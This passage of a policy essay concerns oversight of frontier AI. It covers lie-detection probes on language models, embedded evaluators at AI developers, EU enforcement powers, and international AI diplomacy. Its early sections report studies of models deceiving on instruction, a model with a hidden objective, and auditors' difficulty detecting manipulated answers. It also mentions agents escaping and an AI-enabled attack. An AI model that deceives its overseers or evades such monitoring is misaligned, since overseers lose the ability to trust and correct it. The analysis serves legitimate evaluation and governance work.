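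In another task, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's question with the model's response to a different question. The measure of success was the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of questions. Seeing the score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the average only to about 0.7, so even an auditor with full access would often have been fooled. More data helped little beyond about 100 questions per model.

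The task most relevant to frontier models was detecting lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were trained on transcripts in which a model had either answered honestly or followed an instruction to deceive. The table gives the average AUROC, and the figure of 0.73 is calculated from the reported gain of about 0.17.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
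| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given access to one of the model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts worked slightly better than one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. For this task, a developer could therefore give an evaluator most of the benefit by sharing only the layer nearest the output. With Mistral's model, however, access to deeper layers kept improving the results.

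The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More data often made the probes worse at detecting new kinds of lies, apparently because they had become too specialised. A good lie detector built by an evaluator during a six-week stay may not catch the next model lying for a different reason.

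These results support a more careful discussion of access, but they do not settle how much access an embedded evaluator needs. None of the tasks concerned hacking or weapons, and the largest model was small compared with frontier models. Some charts show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data, but a real auditor could not know which run to choose. The experiments also left out weights, training data, incident logs and internal documents. Goyal and colleagues say their method could be extended to most of these.

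Some evidence favours deeper access. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and others in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. In their paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, Charnock and colleagues define access to include information about training data and safety, and the time available for the work, as well as a view of the model's internals. On time, Transluce's six weeks compare well with the week or less that some testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the pilot runs over Christmas.

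### Independence from the company under review

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome report may not get another invitation. Payment from the developer makes this dependence worse. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, although it says that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". METR is using its own funds, and Transluce is not accepting payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve its staff.

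Goodfire's position is more awkward because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve the models. thezvi thinks the arrangement resembles contract work, and notes that The Information reported OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may be useful safety research, but the public should not count it as an independent check.

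On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter arguing that independent evaluators should not belong to frontier AI companies or do other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluators find. A consulting company that helps businesses deploy AI could have trouble meeting the condition about other business. David Sacks has questioned even METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, although METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

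The AI Office is working on criteria that could make such disputes easier to judge. At an online workshop on 15 July, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to assess systemic risks, and be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its report on the workshop on 21 October and says its views may still change.

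Developers would still choose their evaluators, but a public score could discourage them from choosing weak ones if the Office gave less weight to tests by evaluators with low scores.

### Redactions and trade secrets

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed, as far as it could, the important evidence it was unable to discuss. Readers therefore know what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what it shows, which is a lot to ask because METR itself says the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

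McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding details of how to speed up AI research, but it would be a much weaker one for hiding how often agents had escaped or whether staff had followed a safety procedure.

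The public has no right to see an unredacted assessment, but a regulator with legal powers could request one. If an evaluator gives a developer an unredacted report on a model sold in the EU, the Commission could ask the developer for it under Article 91. Officials could then read the evidence without exposing it to competitors. The Commission is not publicly known to have tried this.

Embedded access also creates a risk of leaks, because evaluators see information that competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to steal. OpenAI and Anthropic have both arranged for evaluators to work on company computers in the companies' offices, which reduces this risk. Refusing embedded access would not remove the risk entirely, because people can learn secrets about a model even through its ordinary interface, according to Goyal and colleagues. Some secrets are also evidence about safety,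 so withholding everything commercially valuable would keep some of that evidence from evaluators.

### Too few evaluators

METR has a team of six at Anthropic, and Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI, which METR is also assessing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. If METR has a blind spot, it may miss the same problem at both companies.

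Only three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. They spent six days there working on seven questions agreed in advance, but could not query the model mainly responsible. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. More people, more time or access to that model would have helped.

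Accenture's investment may train more evaluators, though it will take time. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest a sensible way to divide the work in the meantime. Outside groups can estimate measures such as a fairness gap from many answers, without sending anyone into the company. The few people qualified for embedded work can concentrate on questions that need internal access, such as whether a developer is giving auditors manipulated answers.

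### Whether the EU could require it

On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to propose how embedded evaluations should work, ahead of an online workshop in January 2027. Its questions cover the main disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Among other things, the Office asks:

- whether evaluators should see internal models, incident records and logs, and get notice of new training methods;
- how long they should stay, and who should settle disagreements about scope;
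- on what grounds a developer may redact or delay a report;
- whether a regulator should grade embedded evaluators.

The Office also raises cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators as possible ways to keep evaluators from becoming too close to the company. As examples of the approach, it cites a public letter by the AI Evaluator Forum and a white paper on embedded assessments by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

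Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed the more direct approach of placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. The teams would answer to a public authority, so developers would not choose them and officials would see their findings unredacted. The AI Office would struggle to staff them, because teams of six at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would need 18 people, nearly half of its safety unit.

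The Commission could probably require a developer to allow part of what embedded evaluators do, since an access decision can give its experts the same access to a model as the developer's employees. But the technical means of access listed in Article 92 do not obviously include private conversations with staff or a permanent desk. The Commission could request written answers and documents under Article 91, but the developer's lawyers would have time to prepare them.

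An evaluation must also aim to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. Either purpose could justify a long investigation, but would less easily justify a team that stays indefinitely to look for problems nobody has yet suspected. The Commission's power over unreleased models is also doubtful, and METR's work at Anthropic depended partly on data about such models. The Commission would therefore probably need the developer's consent or a change in the law to set up a permanent team with access to everything METR can see.

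The Commission can make a developer's consent binding if the developer offers it as a commitment in a structured dialogue. A developer under pressure after a serious incident might offer to host independent evaluators. To make that offer binding, the Commission would have to argue that the evaluators' presence reduces the risk as well as measuring it, which is plausible if the developer also agrees to act on their findings. The developer could then no longer send the evaluators away without risking a fine.

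## What each kind of knowledge is worth in international talks

Evaluators inside a developer may learn more than any other outsiders, but a government can know a great deal about AI and still have little say when states discuss it. Knowledge, or the power to obtain it, could give a government standing in four ways:

- It holds facts that others lack.
- It can publish what it finds, and others come to rely on its work.
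- It can attach conditions to a large market, so developers and their home governments have to deal with it.
- Others trust it with secrets.

In international talks, Britain's AISI can offer facts about models, which it can publish or share in confidence, while the EU relies mainly on its market for influence. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026 without inviting Britain or the EU.

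### Exclusive facts and published ones

In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Later that month Liz Kendall, the minister then responsible for AISI, said that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work, as ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reports.

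The interest the minister described is plausible, even though she could be expected to praise her own department. According to the think tank CEPA, governments do not want to depend on developers' claims or on classified American assessments. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that technical credibility, which it attributes to AISI, will do more than competition to bring frontier models under control.

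Publication probably helped Britain more than exclusive access did. A foreign minister could not have quoted a secret assessment of Mythos, however good it was. But once AISI publishes a result, everyone has it, and Britain's only remaining advantage is AISI's ability to produce the next one, which requires access to the next model.

This position proved fragile in September. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, used a trip to the UN General Assembly to propose a leading role for AISI in AI safety and to present Britain as "honest brokers" between nations, Business Standard reports. That same week, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, and President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". AISI's published work had impressed other countries, but it had not given Britain much influence over the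 United States, whose companies build the models.

### The international network

AISI's expertise has given Britain a leading role in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which does not include China. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, and the members first met that November. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name and Britain became its coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. Britain had earned the role. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it often helped other countries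 set up institutes like AISI. It may also have had less competition once the US government lost its enthusiasm for international work on AI safety.

The EU takes part through the AI Office, which has acted as a technical partner. According to the European Commission, the Office and Britain coordinated the network's first joint statement on risk assessment. The Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the Office was one of three members that ran the hacking evaluations in the third joint test, published in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, and the United States is not among them.

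In that exercise the AI Office, AISI and the Australian institute gave two open models the same hacking tasks from two public collections, with ten attempts at each task. They then varied the settings, such as the number of tokens a model could use. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the virtual machines had a larger effect, because the models ran into them on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but an institute that overlooked the faults might have reported a model as weaker than it was.

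Singapore led the other half of the exercise, which tested in nine languages whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. The members also checked whether a language model could replace human judges. The two models they tried disagreed with the human judges about 23% and 28% of the time and were too lenient in most languages.

These are modest findings, but states need them before they can negotiate over test results. If two governments give the same model different scores, they first have to know whether they measured the same thing. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network had just completed its first guidance on the subject when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, score answers and get the best performance out of a model.

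The members have found it harder to agree on what to tell one another. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as an open question, because a full account of a test can help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. Canada's institute has since proposed that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold material such as data on weapons and ways around safeguards. The joint tests avoided the problem by using public tasks and hiding the models' names. Members of the network therefore learn how to test frontier models but do not automatically get access to them.

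### How the institutes look from Washington

According to TNW, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the network's dependence on American models could turn Washington against it. He argues that if the US government treats its lead in AI as a security asset, it could see a British-led group of institutes that relies on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. On this view, American officials would have more reason to limit AISI's access as other governments paid more attention to its findings.

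American policy partly supports McBride. The US centre's official tasks include opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation, and hey.paris, a personal website, quotes another aim from 2025, to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". According to Kelly, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request to withhold models. A senior official defended the request by saying "they're American companies".

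Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, probably to keep a dangerous model in its home country rather than to escape foreign oversight. Foreign companies did not get the model at its release either.

Preston Byrne, a lawyer who commented from the American side, suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", by which he meant its regulation of online speech. If officials in Washington agree with him, AISI could lose access because of speech rules it has nothing to do with.

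Other replies to the loss of Mythos 5.1 put more weight on safety. Miles Brundage pointed out that AISI has more capacity than the US centre, which implies that Americans also lose when AISI cannot test a model. The British government said that the risks cross borders and no country can tackle them alone. TNW added that withholding one model might be a one-off decision, and that the next launch would show whether it was a policy.

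The White House's request in September looked like a policy, but on 12 October Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he attributed the decision to a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III. OpenAI later gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

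McBride's warning was about relying on AISI for more than two years, so it is too early to say that he was wrong. But Washington relented less than three weeks after the request became public, which it probably would not have done if it saw AISI mainly as a foreign regulator. The way Britain recovered its access is less reassuring. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Martha Dacombe, 2026) describes AISI's access as "a system of patronage" that depends on the goodwill of American companies and now, officials suspect, of the US government. The fact that a minister had to thank the king for a testing arrangement supports that description.

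### What the European market can do

Developers cannot withdraw from the EU's rules as easily, because they would have to give up European customers. The Commission's earlier enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests how companies may respond to such rules. Christoph recalls that within months of the main duties taking effect, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, among others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms that had treated the law as a formality began to take it more seriously.

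The Commission has sent binding information requests about AI to several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung. This gives it an advantage over AISI, whose agreements do not cover Chinese developers. British and American testers can download a Chinese model's weights, but they cannot learn from the weights how the developer monitors its agents or what has gone wrong in its tests. If the companies answered candidly, the EU would have facts that Britain and the United States could not easily get. The public does not know what the companies answered, or whether the requests dealt with safety or only with copyright.

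A developer that gives its model away has less to lose in Europe. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, notes that Italy banned the DeepSeek app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights. The representative a foreign developer must appoint in the EU cannot withdraw a file that people have already copied. CEPS suggests putting duties on the platforms that distribute such files, including GitHub and Hugging Face. This would make the files harder to find, though CEPS notes that they also spread through mirrors and file-sharing networks.

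The market also doesn't help when a developer withholds a model. CEPS complains that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to petition a private American company for weeks to see Mythos, and describes the EU as "queuing" for technology it should be shaping.

### The push for a global agreement

The EU has tried to use its position as a regulator to influence other states. In September António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, told the UN General Assembly that the world needed common AI rules and that the UN should have a "central role" in setting them (The Brussels Times, *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*, 2026).

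Trump was not persuaded, but the EU saw a new opportunity when his party lost both chambers of Congress in November. *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* (Financial Times, 2026) reported that the EU hoped voters' anger at technology companies would make a deal more likely. According to Uuk, who summarises the article, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but said it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7 and G20 groups of leading economies and through the UN.

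The hope may be premature. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and the president will still conduct American diplomacy. EU leaders are not in a hurry either, having held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin and agreed to return to it on 5 February 2027, according to *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* in The Brussels Times.

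Virkkunen argued for a global agreement because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are often international and likely to recur. This is a good argument, but any government could have made it from news reports. The Commission's legal powers will strengthen its position in these talks only if it eventually brings evidence that nobody else has.

Canada has a more definite proposal. In September its prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). It would be based on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do. Narcity's *Minister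 says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that he discussed the proposal with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, and that von der Leyen has promised to work with countries including Canada on evaluation and early warnings.

The proposal gives the board two rather different jobs, making recommendations and evaluating unreleased models. The board can base recommendations on whatever its members choose to report, but it can't evaluate unreleased models unless developers hand them over, and Canada has no more power than Britain to make American companies do so. The EU could require some access to models on its own market, but it would still need a legal basis for letting an international body share that access.

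On 3 December Solomon called the board urgent, days after Canada disclosed an AI-enabled attack on government systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. He would not confirm that anyone would set it up, saying only, "We're working with our allies" (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

### What the Commission may tell other governments

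The AI Office could not freely disclose valuable information from a developer at a G7 meeting. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission to protect confidential information it obtains under the Act, including trade secrets and source code. But it allows the Commission to exchange such information with regulatory authorities outside the EU where necessary, if an arrangement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality.

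The term "regulatory authorities" may not cover AISI or the US centre. The British government has insisted that AISI is not a regulator, and the US centre is not one either. On a plain reading, the Commission might therefore be unable to send a developer's confidential Model Report to the two institutes best able to use it. Lawyers might read the term more broadly. The developer could also agree to the exchange or give the institutes the report directly, but the EU would then again depend on the developer's goodwill.

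The EU could build on some existing arrangements. In 2024 the Commission and Singapore agreed that the AI Office and Singapore's institute would exchange information and test models together, according to Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024). But an agreement to cooperate does not necessarily provide the strong confidentiality guarantees that Article 78 requires.

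The Commission can share general conclusions more freely. It could probably tell other governments how many developers had reported escapes by their agents, or which safeguards tended to fail, without disclosing any company's secrets. Totals are safest when they cover many companies. The Commission asked only OpenAI and Anthropic its November questions about incidents, so if it published their combined number of incidents, each company could subtract its own and learn the other's.

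The Commission requests information to check whether a developer complies with the Act, so a company that later recognised its answers in the EU's negotiating position might object and be more guarded the next time. Christoph hopes that the Act will produce "portable" information that regulators elsewhere can build on. Making the most sensitive material portable will require new agreements between governments as well as good answers from developers.

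AISI must also keep some information confidential, but it can agree with each developer on what it may share, and it has a memorandum with the US centre on sharing research and testing. This makes it easier for AISI to join private talks between allies. Developers have trusted it with models before release, while many hesitated to give them to a regulator. That trust did not protect AISI in September, however, because the White House could ask the companies to withhold their models regardless of what they thought of AISI.

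### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence".

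The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, which draws on The Hindu, gives the same account. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from their meeting included this. It is therefore hard to know how much either side has promised.

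AISI specialises in pre-release testing and the EU has a law on reporting incidents, yet neither Britain nor the EU has a seat. None of the four ways to gain standing explains this choice well. The US centre has a fraction of AISI's budget and had stopped publishing its assessments. The two governments taking part do not trust each other with secrets, which is partly why a warning channel is useful. Their markets may have mattered more, since the same series of summits dealt with tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, but the EU also has a large market.

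A better explanation for the choice is who builds frontier models. American and Chinese companies develop nearly all of them, so Washington and Beijing are best placed to restrain the developers, and each has reason to fear what the other's models might do. China has also attracted partners without first becoming known for independent testing. In July, 29 countries joined its new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, though TNW's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* described the plan as having few specifics.

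One dialogue between the United States and China cannot settle what earns a country a seat, because the two are also military rivals and the world's largest economies, and they might have set up a similar channel for any dangerous technology. France has its own developer, Mistral, but no seat, so building models does not seem to be enough unless they are among the very best.

A government with leading developers can also decide how much other governments learn. The US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June and asked for a delay in British testing in September. Britain knew a lot about frontier models while the US government was content for it to know, so some of the link between knowledge and standing may exist because standing brings knowledge.

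Britain's technology companies may also give it leverage in talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that they could do this by offering the United States and China something those countries need in return for their AI. AISI's tests could support this leverage but not replace it.

Knowledge could still affect what the two powers agree on. If they want to compare tests, they will need methods that both accept, and the international network has already written down some testing methods. The United States belongs to the network and has tested a Chinese model jointly with AISI, so British methods could reach the talks through American officials. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

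Before a government can pass on a warning through the incident channel, it has to hear of the incident. Congress has not yet required developers to report incidents, and OpenAI told Australia about a break-in more than ten weeks after it happened. The EU's reporting duty covers American and Chinese developers if their most capable models are on the European market, so the AI Office could learn of an incident before Washington or Beijing did. It would then have information that both wanted.
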